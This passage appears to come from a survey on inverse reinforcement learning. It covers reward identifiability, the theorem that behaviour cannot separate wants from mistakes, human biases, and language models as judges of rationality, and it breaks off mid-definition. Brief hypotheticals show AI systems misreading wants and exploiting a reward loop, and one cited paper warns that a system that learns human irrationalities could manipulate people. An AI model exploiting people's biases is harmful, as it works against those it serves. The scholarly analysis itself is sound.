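Now the door to B begins to stick, and from A it opens on only half the attempts. The analyst assigned the reward of 9 to trying the door, because every attempt in the data succeeded. A system that maximises this reward tries the door until it opens, walks back out at a penalty of 9, and starts again. Each round trip takes two attempts on average, so the system gains 18 and loses 9. It spends a third of its time in B, where the person would have stayed for good. If the analyst had assigned the 9 to arriving in B, the system would have stayed there too, but the analyst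 could not have told from the original behaviour which version was right.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, after removing differences due to shaping, redistribution and scale. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward function instead of the other loses little. They don't use plain numerical distance because R and 100R are far apart but rank policies identically, while a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank them in opposite orders. For all the standard behavioural models, if the transition probabilities change at all, the reward functions that fit the old behaviour include pairs whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1. The same is true if the discount rate changes, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. A learner that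 assumes a slightly wrong discount rate or slightly wrong dynamics has a similar problem.

A tiny change in the odds can have a large effect when the rewards are large. If the earlier action with two equally likely results has rewards of 1,000,000 and −1,000,000, the average is zero. Moving the odds from 50:50 to 51:49 raises the average to 20,000, which outweighs anything the person actually cares about.

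This is a worst case. A learner biased towards small rewards would never produce numbers like these, and may well transfer successfully. However, the door example needed no number larger than 9.

### Observing the same person in several environments

Watching a person in more than one environment can remove some of the ambiguity about their rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this ambiguity experimental and distinguish it from representational ambiguity, which remains however many environments are observed. They assume that the person behaves optimally and that the reward depends only on the state. Under these assumptions, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change behaviour in any environment. They advise ignoring this representational ambiguity, as one would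 ignore whether somebody counts in dollars or cents.

In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, which lies on some of the shortest paths, is mildly rewarding too. Moving the walls shows which is true. In one arrangement, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which also shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

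An experimenter who can build any environment on the same set of states needs surprisingly few of them:

1. Give the agent a straight choice between two states, and do this for many pairs at once. Each new environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The worst state can be found in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds, halving the range each time, until the agent is nearly indifferent.

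If the agent is indifferent between a state and a 30% chance of the best one, that state has a reward of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic, but it is close to what Shah's definition of ambitious value learning permits, since his experimenter can place a person in any simulated environment. So if people acted optimally and wanted the same things in every environment, partial identifiability would not in principle prevent ambitious value learning. The serious doubts are about those two conditions.

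Amin and Singh also tested a weaker experimenter, who could only put up walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They tried 100 random mazes one at a time, with a range of settings, and even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 for at least one square. A better strategy is to choose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that this needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

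If behaviour is noisy in the way the causal entropy model describes, observing it in two environments can be enough to identify the reward function. Cao and colleagues prove that if the reward function stays the same, behaviour under two discount rates, or under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, determines it up to an added constant. In the two-state world, somebody whose true reward is zero and somebody with the shaped rewards are both indifferent at a discount rate of 0.9. At 0.5, the first is still indifferent but the second tends to go to B.

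The only other outcome the theorem allows is that no reward function fits both sets of behaviour. The second environment can therefore reveal a wrong assumption, which a single environment never could.

If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred rewards. Nobody can set Alice's discount rate, and comparing her with a more patient person may not help, because that person may also want different things. Changing the transition probabilities is easier, but it resolves only some of the ambiguity. If rewards can depend on the state where a step ends, shaping is undetectable under any dynamics, but it is also harmless as long as the discount rate does not change.

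*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked, necessary and sufficient condition for a set of experts to determine the reward up to a constant. It also shows, perhaps more practically, that the data are sometimes sufficient to train an optimal agent for one particular new environment even when the reward remains ambiguous. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* similarly aims only for a reward function under which the other player would respond in about the same way. Even this can be impossible if the learner sees only one fixed pair of policies.

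Observing more people helps only if they behave differently from those already observed. In the method of Kim and colleagues, the analyst declares how far each person may fall short of optimal behaviour. Adding a person is certain to narrow the set of possible reward functions if she does enough things, relative to her declared shortfall, that nobody else in the data has done. Someone who repeats what the others did, with the same declared shortfall, does not narrow it. A constant reward function stays in the set however many people are added.

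### Deadlines and changing wants

A deadline can substitute for a second discount rate. A different Kim and colleagues proved this in 2021 for environments where the outcome of every action is certain, and Cao and colleagues extended the proof to uncertain outcomes. The person's wants must stay the same throughout, and the learner must know what the final state is worth to her.

The person's choice on the last step depends only on immediate reward, because no steps follow it. Her earlier choices then show how much reward she expects from each state. Somebody with the shaped rewards from the table would move to B on the last step, because she would get the 9 and none of the −1s. Somebody with zero reward would still be indifferent. If each action has only one possible outcome, and the person can stay in the starting state and reach every other state within d steps, a deadline d + 1 steps away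 is enough. The learner needs to see many runs up to the deadline, because her policy changes as it approaches.

The result fails if the environment forces a strict pattern of movement. If Alice has to alternate between home and work, adding 1 to the reward of every step at home and subtracting 1/γ from the reward of every step at work does not change any of her choices.

Identification also fails if the person's wants can change over time. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that may differ at every step, which lets the analyst choose a separate list of state values for each step. With 100 states and 50 steps, behaviour leaves 5,000 numbers undetermined, whereas with a fixed reward function and a suitable deadline it leaves only a constant undetermined.

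One way to narrow down the possible explanations of a person's behaviour is to look for the one with the fewest changes in her reward function. An algorithm can do this by starting at the end of the observed behaviour and working backwards, extending each stretch for as long as one reward function can explain it. It provably finds the smallest possible number of switches in a reasonable amount of computing time. An alternative is to assume that all the rewards are combinations of a few features. But a person can change what she wants in a way that a constant reward function explains just as well, and the first method would then detect no change.

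### When beliefs are unknown too

So far the learner has assumed that Alice's beliefs are correct. Cao and colleagues, for example, estimate the transition probabilities from the record and treat her choices as a response to those same probabilities. Rawat and Rust's survey is about inferring beliefs as well as preferences.

Inferring beliefs and values together adds another ambiguity. Alice's vegetables were worth 1.7 to her on the assumption that she is certain they will bring better health tomorrow and values better health at 3. If she instead thinks the chance is even but values better health at 6, they are still worth 1.7, and she would choose the same dinners. If a doctor then convinced her that vegetables always work, their value to her would stay at 1.7 in the first case but rise to 4.4 in the second. To tell the two cases apart in advance, an observer would have to ask her what she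 believes, or watch her in situations where she knows the odds.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study the reverse case, where the observer can see the utility of each outcome but not the agent's beliefs. Their agents are AI systems, though the argument would apply equally to people. They assume that the agent makes the best choice according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watches it.

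In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. The question is what the AI would choose for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. In the original data, 40% of patients have that level anyway. For the other 60%, the data don't show what outcome the AI expects if a drug changes their blood pressure. So its expected outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1 and from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0.

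These ranges overlap. In the AI's own view, the advantage of treatment 1 could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer cannot rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision. The condition is easier to meet if the new situation was already common in the data. They also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

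## Separating what people want from their mistakes

If a learner knows that Alice follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, it can infer a lot about what she wants from her choices, and further experiments can often remove the remaining ambiguity. But nobody knows what formula real people follow. The learner then has to infer both Alice's wants and her mistakes from the same behaviour, and it needs an extra assumption to tell them apart.

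### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano isolates this difficulty by assuming away all the others. He supposes we have a computer with unlimited time and memory, and a table that lists what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He calls this the easy goal inference problem because it leaves out collecting data and computing with them. He nevertheless considers it far from solved, and thinks it would be hard even if the person made fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

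A system that follows the table only imitates Alice. To do better, it has to depart from the table somewhere, and only the behavioural model can determine where. Christiano writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". If Alice's two park visits in ten were mistakes, and β = 1, an assistant that books the café every day gains her 0.28 per afternoon on average, but if she was responding to the weather, there is nothing to gain. Her choices fit both explanations, so the whole improvement over imitation comes from the assumption about mistakes.

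Machine learning usually improves models by reducing their prediction errors, but the table leaves none to reduce. Christiano doubts that modelling how people depart from rationality would be any easier than modelling all of their behaviour. He also thinks cognitive science is more likely to conclude that the question was badly defined than to answer it. The most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which is not the same as what people want. Simple models of human error have been good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but he expects them to fail for designing a city or running a company.

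### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove theorems about this difficulty. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The learner knows π and the environment perfectly, and has to find the right pair. They assume for simplicity that π picks one definite action in each state and that every reward lies between −1 and 1.

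Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that always returns that policy, whatever reward function it receives. A planner is like a table with one row for each reward function, showing what a person with those wants would do. Perfect observation gives the learner the contents of one row, but not the reward function that labels it or the contents of any other row.

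More environments do not help, even with the unlimited supply that Shah's definition allows. Amin and Singh could identify rewards that way only by assuming that behaviour is optimal. Without such an assumption, each new environment only adds more behaviour that the planner must fit.

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how much a system could lose by acting in such ignorance. The regret of a policy is the expected return of the best policy minus the expected return of this one, both under the true reward function. Everitt and colleagues had proved a bound in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward, and it carries over. For any policy π that the system might follow,

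max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max Reg(π′, R),

where the maximum on the left runs over all reward functions, and the maximum on the right runs over all policies π′ as well. In other words, some reward function makes the system's policy at least half as bad as the worst mistake possible.

To see why, we can take the reward function R with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. A policy that is nearly the best for R is nearly the worst for −R. Any policy's regrets under R and −R add up to the full gap, so at least one is half the gap or more. Both R and −R are compatible with everything the person did, so the system cannot rule out either.

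In the café example, an assistant could lose as much as 2 per afternoon by choosing a place worth −1 over a place worth 1. It risks that loss if it always books the café. If it tosses a coin, it loses at most 1 on average, and no other rule has a better guarantee. So an assistant that assumed nothing about how Alice plans could not guarantee her a better result than a coin toss, even after watching her for years.

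### Five explanations of the same afternoons

Changing the sign of β reverses the inferred preference. Alice's ten afternoons fixed only the product βΔ = 1.39, where Δ is the café's advantage. So far β has been positive, but the formula also works for β = −1, which describes someone who usually picks the worse option. In that case Δ = −1.39, which means Alice prefers the park.

Armstrong and Mindermann define this reversal for any planner. The negative of a planner p is the planner −p that maps each reward function R to the policy p would produce for −R, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible with a policy, then so is (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel.

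They also construct three pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy. The table shows them applied to Alice, on the assumption that her policy specifies a place for each date.

| How Alice chooses | What she wants | What an assistant would do for her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usually picks the better place (β = 1) | Café better by 1.39 | Book the café every day |
| Usually picks the worse place (β = −1) | Park better by 1.39 | Book the park every day |
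| Follows a fixed schedule, whatever she wants | Nothing: every reward is 0 | Anything at all |
| Always takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Copy her schedule exactly |
| Always takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Never do what she would have done |

All five rows fit a person who spends eight afternoons out of ten in the café. She never makes a mistake if she follows a fixed schedule and wants nothing, or if she always takes the highest reward, but she makes one every day if she always takes the lowest reward.

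### Why simplicity does not settle it

A planner that ignores its input looks like a cheat, and scientists have a standard way of dealing with cheats. Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and people prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer programme that outputs a description of the thing in question. One might expect the degenerate pairs to be long and contrived by this measure, but they are close to the shortest possible:

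1. Take the shortest programme for any compatible pair (p, R).
2. Add an instruction that applies p to R. The programme now produces the policy π.
3. Add a few instructions that turn π into a degenerate pair, such as "ignore the reward and follow π" together with a reward of zero.

Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest compatible pair. The negated pair (−p, −R) needs only two extra minus signs. A planner that minimises reward is no more complicated than one that maximises it, so simplicity hardly distinguishes what a person wants from the opposite.

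Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results, but only for a "reasonable" programming language, in which these basic operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Switching languages changes all complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Still, a language designed to favour the true pair wouldn't help anyone find it, because the designer would need to know the pair already.

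A more important limitation is that an explanation can be almost as simple as another and still be much less probable. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so one that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. Observation would never change those odds, because the competing pairs predict the same behaviour. If the right pair were the shortest by a clear margin, the learner would find it.

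Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is considerably more complex than the simplest pair (their Conjecture 9). They give mostly qualitative arguments and no proof, because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and such a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

They point out that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and this anchoring bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to get such details right in every situation. Philosophers and economists have also searched, in some cases for thousands of years, for a simple way to work out what people want from how they behave, without finding one.

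It is not clear how much this proves, because human behaviour is intricate too. The argument depends on the right pair being longer than the shortest programme that generates the behaviour, and that programme might well contain Alice's wants and her way of planning as two of its parts. In that case the right pair would be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. One could make the same argument about physics, since an empty starting state and a law that lists every event in history would explain everything, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of physics.

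Disagreement about what is rational is better evidence for the conjecture. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair therefore has to reflect somebody's standard of rationality, and Alice's behaviour does not contain that information. Unless there is a short way to derive the standard from her behaviour, the pair has to be longer than the policy.

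Even if the conjecture is false, the negated pair remains. The learner's confidence that Alice doesn't want the opposite of what she seems to want would then depend on how many bits it takes to encode a minus sign.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count running time, but the planner that ignores its input is fast as well as short, so it still scores well. Another suggestion is to require the planner and reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three degenerate pairs, but a learner can still meet the requirement by using one of them in half of all states and another in the rest.

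### How people infer each other's goals

People infer each other's wants all the time and often agree, even though there is a proof that behaviour alone is not enough to do this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people too, so people must be using something besides observation. They call this a normative assumption, a belief about which wants are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that cannot be deduced from behaviour alone. They compare their result to Hume's argument that facts about what is do not imply conclusions about what ought to be.

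Shah makes a similar suggestion in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, where he finds it perplexing that people so easily tell rational behaviour from its exact opposite. He writes that perhaps we have built-in priors that connect behaviour with preferences, and could give them to AI systems. One reader doubted that there was a relevant difference between a business owner who wants profit and pursues it well and one who wants losses and is perfectly bad at achieving them. The reader could not have said which was which. Shah answered that he would not believe the story about the second owner, because he has a strong prior, perhaps an innate one, that people pursue what they want. But the difference would matter to anyone trying to help, because an adviser who believed the story would try to bankrupt the second business.

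Another reader suggested that people understand each other by using their own, very similar brains to simulate other minds. As evidence, the reader pointed out that we have more trouble inferring the goals of people whose brains work unusually.

Shared assumptions can still be false. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) draws on two sets of psychological data that show this. In one, people saw 47 choices that somebody else had made between groups of sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular sweet. Giving up two other sweets to get it, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. The rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes nearly rational choice. In the other, people chose for themselves between thousands of pairs of gambles,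 and their choices correlated at only 0.48 with picking the gamble of higher expected value. So people interpret each other as much more rational than they are. A learner that copied how we interpret each other would agree with us about what Alice wants, and would probably make the same errors.

### Looking at how the brain computes

The theorems concern behaviour, so one possible response is to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker in which Alice has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the last two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have judged the odds from the cards. Alternatively, she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will. Both explanations fit the call, though their reward functions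 are exact opposites.

If Alice were a computer programme, someone could find out what she wants by reading her code, provided that a variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. One version of the code would estimate that chance from the cards and call if it is above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. A brain has no such labels, so someone would have to work out what each pattern of activity means. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans could help, since they show to some extent how the brain handles particular concepts and images.

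Researchers can already inspect the internals of AI systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges an agent's behaviour against the agent's own internal beliefs as well as the facts, which can help distinguish a strange goal from a false belief. But if Alice's brain is not divided into wants and faults, even a complete wiring diagram of it would not settle which parts to count as which. Inspection gives the learner much more evidence, but the learner still needs a normative assumption to interpret it.

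### Where the assumptions could come from

Some researchers specify their own assumption about how people err, such as a particular bias, and estimate its strength along with the rewards. Others hope to find a source of such assumptions that covers more of human life.

What people say about themselves is an obvious source of evidence about which of their actions are mistakes. If Alice comes home from the park and says she wishes she had gone to the café, most of us would count going to the park as a mistake. Shah proposes building in the assumption that regret is bad, or that lying about values resembles lying about facts. He also suggests assuming that speech and actions should mostly reflect the same wants, with rules for cases where they conflict. Without such assumptions, speech is just more behaviour, and a learner could explain Alice's remark by a planner that makes her say such things,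 just as it explains her visits to the park.

Speech can reduce other kinds of ambiguity. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a robot learns from demonstrations paired with spoken instructions. The instructions indicate which features of the scene matter, and the demonstrations help clarify vague instructions. But the method still models the person as noisily rational, so the assumption about mistakes comes from the designers, not from the speech.

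Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, asks how many such assumptions a learner would need. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough. A learner that is told that anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational forms roughly the right concepts of preference, belief and bias. It can then use psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction as evidence about what people want, and recognise lies and exaggerations. In the pessimistic scenario, wants and biases are too entangled for this to work. The learner gets the labelled examples right but makes large errors on everything else. Greater intelligence does not help, because the categories are poorly defined.

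Anchoring shows why Armstrong takes the pessimistic scenario seriously. Someone who pays more for chocolate after thinking of a high number could be making a mistake, but her case is formally very similar to that of someone who enjoys chocolate more by candlelight, which we would call a taste. Armstrong adds that the brain reuses its mechanisms, so that moral feelings about purity draw on disgust.

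Sammy Martin, a reader of the post, proposed using what people approve of as a second source of information. People discount the future more steeply in what they do than in what they say they prefer, and they also show different racial bias in what they do and what they approve of. Where actions and approval differ, at least one must reflect a bias. Using both sources could mean fewer assumptions, though the learner would still need to know which to trust when they conflict.

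Experimenters can also set people tasks in which the goal is known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on behaviour paired with the true rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a behavioural model. The behaviour can be clumsy, or a gesture that was never meant to achieve the goal. They prove that with enough data the method becomes as accurate as the behaviour allows, and it came close to the maximum score on an existing test with suboptimal agents. However, the behaviour must be of the same kind in training and in use. An experimenter can tell a volunteer to move a block to a red square and know what she is trying to do, but has no comparable way to get correct labels for what she wants from her life, so whoever writes those labels supplies the normative assumption.

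Experiments can help when a person's goals are unknown, if the analyst has already narrowed down the possible planners. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly picks among options with unknown success rates, while an observer sees her choices but not the results. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and she mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. She then sees success 70% of the time. If she misjudges the other options in the same way, her choices are statistically identical to those of a user who sees results accurately and has better options. An observer who only watches cannot do better than guess which user it is observing.

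If the user instead has confirmation bias and hardly registers the failures of an option she already trusts, the observer can detect this by making that option fail many times in a row. An accurate user gives up on the option, whereas a biased user who was confident enough at the start keeps choosing it. But because the observer began with only these two explanations, the test would also count a user as biased if she kept choosing the option because she likes it for reasons unrelated to success.

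### From some values to others

If a learner already knows some of a person's values, it can infer many more. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health. He proposes that the value of an outcome is its intrinsic reward plus the difference it makes to other things the person values.

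Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Flu is worth −10 to her, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. She expects −3 without it and −1 with it, so the vaccination is worth 2 to her even if she gets no pleasure from it. An ordinary IRL method might infer that she likes being vaccinated. A method that infers she wants the vaccine only to avoid flu can predict that she would not want it if she were immune.

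Background knowledge can also expose mistakes. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from the shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may think it is tuna. A learner with evidence that Ben hates anchovies will assign a higher probability to a mistake.

This approach assumes that people's values fit together rationally, and it needs some correct values to start from. If the learner begins with every intrinsic reward reversed, the formula reverses every other value too, and the result is just as coherent. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what to do about wants that depend on false beliefs. If somebody enjoys smoking only because they think it is harmless, knowing how their values fit together does not settle whether an assistant should serve what they want now or what they would want if they knew better.

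### Language models as a source of assumptions

Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing about what people want and the mistakes they make, so they are a partial test of Armstrong's optimistic scenario. The evidence so far is mixed.

In the experiment with sweets, Liu and colleagues gave language models the same judgement task as the human participants. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.97. With electric shocks in place of sweets, the correlation was 0.87. That was higher than the model's correlation with any of the rational theories, so where people departed from those theories, the model tended to depart in the same way.

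*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) applies this ability. A language model generates hypotheses about what an agent might want and estimates how likely the agent's actions would be under each hypothesis. The method then uses these estimates to infer the agent's most plausible preferences. The language model replaces a handwritten model of behaviour. In the paper's first study, the method's inferences from the agents' actions were appropriate.

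When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step about which gamble people would pick, it predicted more rational choices than people made. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with which gamble had the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. The correlation between its predictions and those choices was only 0.61. When it was asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what the people had done.

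Language models' own decisions are not a reliable guide to human mistakes either. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) finds that they act as consistent, outcome-driven agents and do not replicate human thinking. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) finds that larger or more advanced models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences, such as how much losses matter compared with gains, but that the large advanced models often answer questions about beliefs rationally where people do not. Today's much stronger models may predict human errors better, since the large models tested in that paper include GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and Liu and colleagues ran their sweets experiment in spring 2024.

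These results suggest that language models have learned much the same assumptions people use to interpret each other. This is probably enough to rule out the stranger rows of the table, since no ordinary text about cafés would lead a reader to think that Alice goes to one because she hates it. But people's assumptions make others look more rational than they are, so a learner that shares them will tend to mistake a bias for a preference. For example, it might conclude that a shopper influenced by anchoring is happy to pay more.

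Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that an AI system could mistake people's irrationality for their values and optimise for it. They argue that separating the two correctly is also dangerous, because a system that has learned exactly where people go wrong can exploit them.

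## Modelling human mistakes, and the cost of a slightly wrong model

If behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes, the analyst can specify a mistake that psychologists have documented and have the learner estimate how prone Alice is to it. This improves on Boltzmann noise when people repeatedly err in the same direction. For example, if someone smokes every day but wishes she could quit, a learner that models mistakes only as occasional slips will predict her smoking very well but infer that she wants to smoke.

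### Temptation and false beliefs

The smoker example comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), which describes a Bayesian learner that allows for two kinds of human mistake. One is a false belief, such as not knowing that a restaurant has closed. The other is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value and k measures impatience. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so Alice would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so she prefers to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. A fixed discount rate γ never produces this reversal, because each extra day of delay reduces the reward's value by the same fraction.

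A naive planner does not foresee that she will change her mind, while a sophisticated planner does and takes precautions. In one example, a doughnut shop lies on Alice's shortest route to a vegetarian café. If Alice is naive, she sets out for the café but goes into the doughnut shop on the way. If she is sophisticated, she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A liking for doughnuts alone would not explain the naive route, because another branch of the shop is closer to her starting point.

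The learner assigns a probability to every combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planner. In one test, it sees Alice make three trips. She eats doughnuts on two of them and reaches the café on the other, by the long route. A learner whose model leaves out temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. The richer model, which includes temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café.

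Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them thought Alice preferred the café. That is 27 people against 23, which could easily be chance. A separate experiment with 120 people gives clearer support. The participants already had evidence that Alice liked the café, and they rated temptation the best explanation of the naive route and avoiding temptation the best explanation of the long one. But people tend to see each other as more rational than they are, so agreement with human judges does not show that the model is right. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

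An essay by Steinhardt and Evans describes a simulation of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working has a utility of -1 for her, and finishing brings a reward R a little later, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. The learner knows the utility of working and has to infer R. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the ninth.

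Hyperbolic discounting can explain this. Suppose k = 1, R = 2.4, and the reward arrives the day after she works. Ignoring the tiny penalty, working today is worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3. She puts the task off, and the next morning the numbers are the same. On the last day she can't put it off any more, so she works, because 0.2 is more than the 0 she would get from not working.

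Steinhardt and Evans compared two learners. The standard one assumes that Alice acts optimally apart from an unknown amount of noise. After she has waited six days, it is very confident that the task is worth less to her than the effort. When she finishes on the last day, its estimate of R ends up not much higher than where it started, because it now attributes all her behaviour to noise. The second learner allows for hyperbolic discounting and never becomes confident that she doesn't care. An assistant that relied on the standard learner might have removed the task from her calendar on day seven.

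Assuming the wrong kind of mistake can also mislead a learner. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She has underestimated the work, as people often do. A learner that accounts only for impatience might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant might then delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again. No one is likely to have a complete list of mistakes, either. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who keeps forgetting her passwords, and a learner might infer that she likes resetting them.

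Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tried many models of error from behavioural psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and these errors shrank as the models improved. They also found that an irrational person can reveal more about her reward than a rational one, if the learner models her mistakes correctly. In one example, a person stands near a hole with two rewards in reach. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so the learner can't infer her preference from that move. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more.

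### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tried to infer how a person plans, as well as the person's rewards, without assuming any particular mistake. They represent the person's planning as a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns the probability of each move. Its layers imitate the steps of an ordinary planning algorithm. The same kind of training can adjust the network to reproduce the person's behaviour when the rewards are known, or adjust the rewards when the network is fixed.

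Since some planner can reconcile any reward function with any behaviour, they had to assume something. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions:

- The learner knows the person's rewards in some tasks. It trains the network on those tasks and then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
- The person is close to optimal. The learner first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person.

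They tested both methods on twelve simulated people in random 14-by-14 mazes, where seven squares carried rewards. Six were noiseless: an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two that misjudged the odds of slipping. The other six were noisy versions of these. They gave each learner 8,000 examples of behaviour, and gave the first method the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a system earned when it planned with the inferred rewards.

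| How the learner models the person | Average of all twelve | Optimal person | Naive discounter | Boltzmann-rational person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained to imitate an optimal planner | 67.0% | 87.3% | 86.4% | 8.5% |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann-rational planner | 79.7% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 90.7% |
| Network trained on the person, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.1% | 91.4% |
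| Network and rewards trained together, from an optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Network and rewards trained together, from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planning calculation that assumes optimality | 71.9% | 98.1% | 96.1% | 8.7% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. Shah and colleagues still concluded that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighed this benefit, because an exact calculation earned 98.1% when the person was optimal. But that case suits the exact calculation best. With a Boltzmann-rational person it earned only 8.7%, and its average over all twelve was lower than that of both successful learned planners.

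Joint training from a random start predicted behaviour best, but the rewards it produced were almost worthless and earned 2.6%. When the experimenters moved the walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner. Choosing between the methods by their predictions would therefore have meant picking the one with the worse rewards.

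### A measure of how wrong the answer is

No behavioural model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model leads to nearly right rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) formalises this question, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends it to errors of different sizes.

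Let f be the learner's behavioural model and g the way the person really behaves. Each takes a reward function and returns a policy. The person has a true reward function R, the learner observes g(R), and with unlimited data it settles on some R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R). The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

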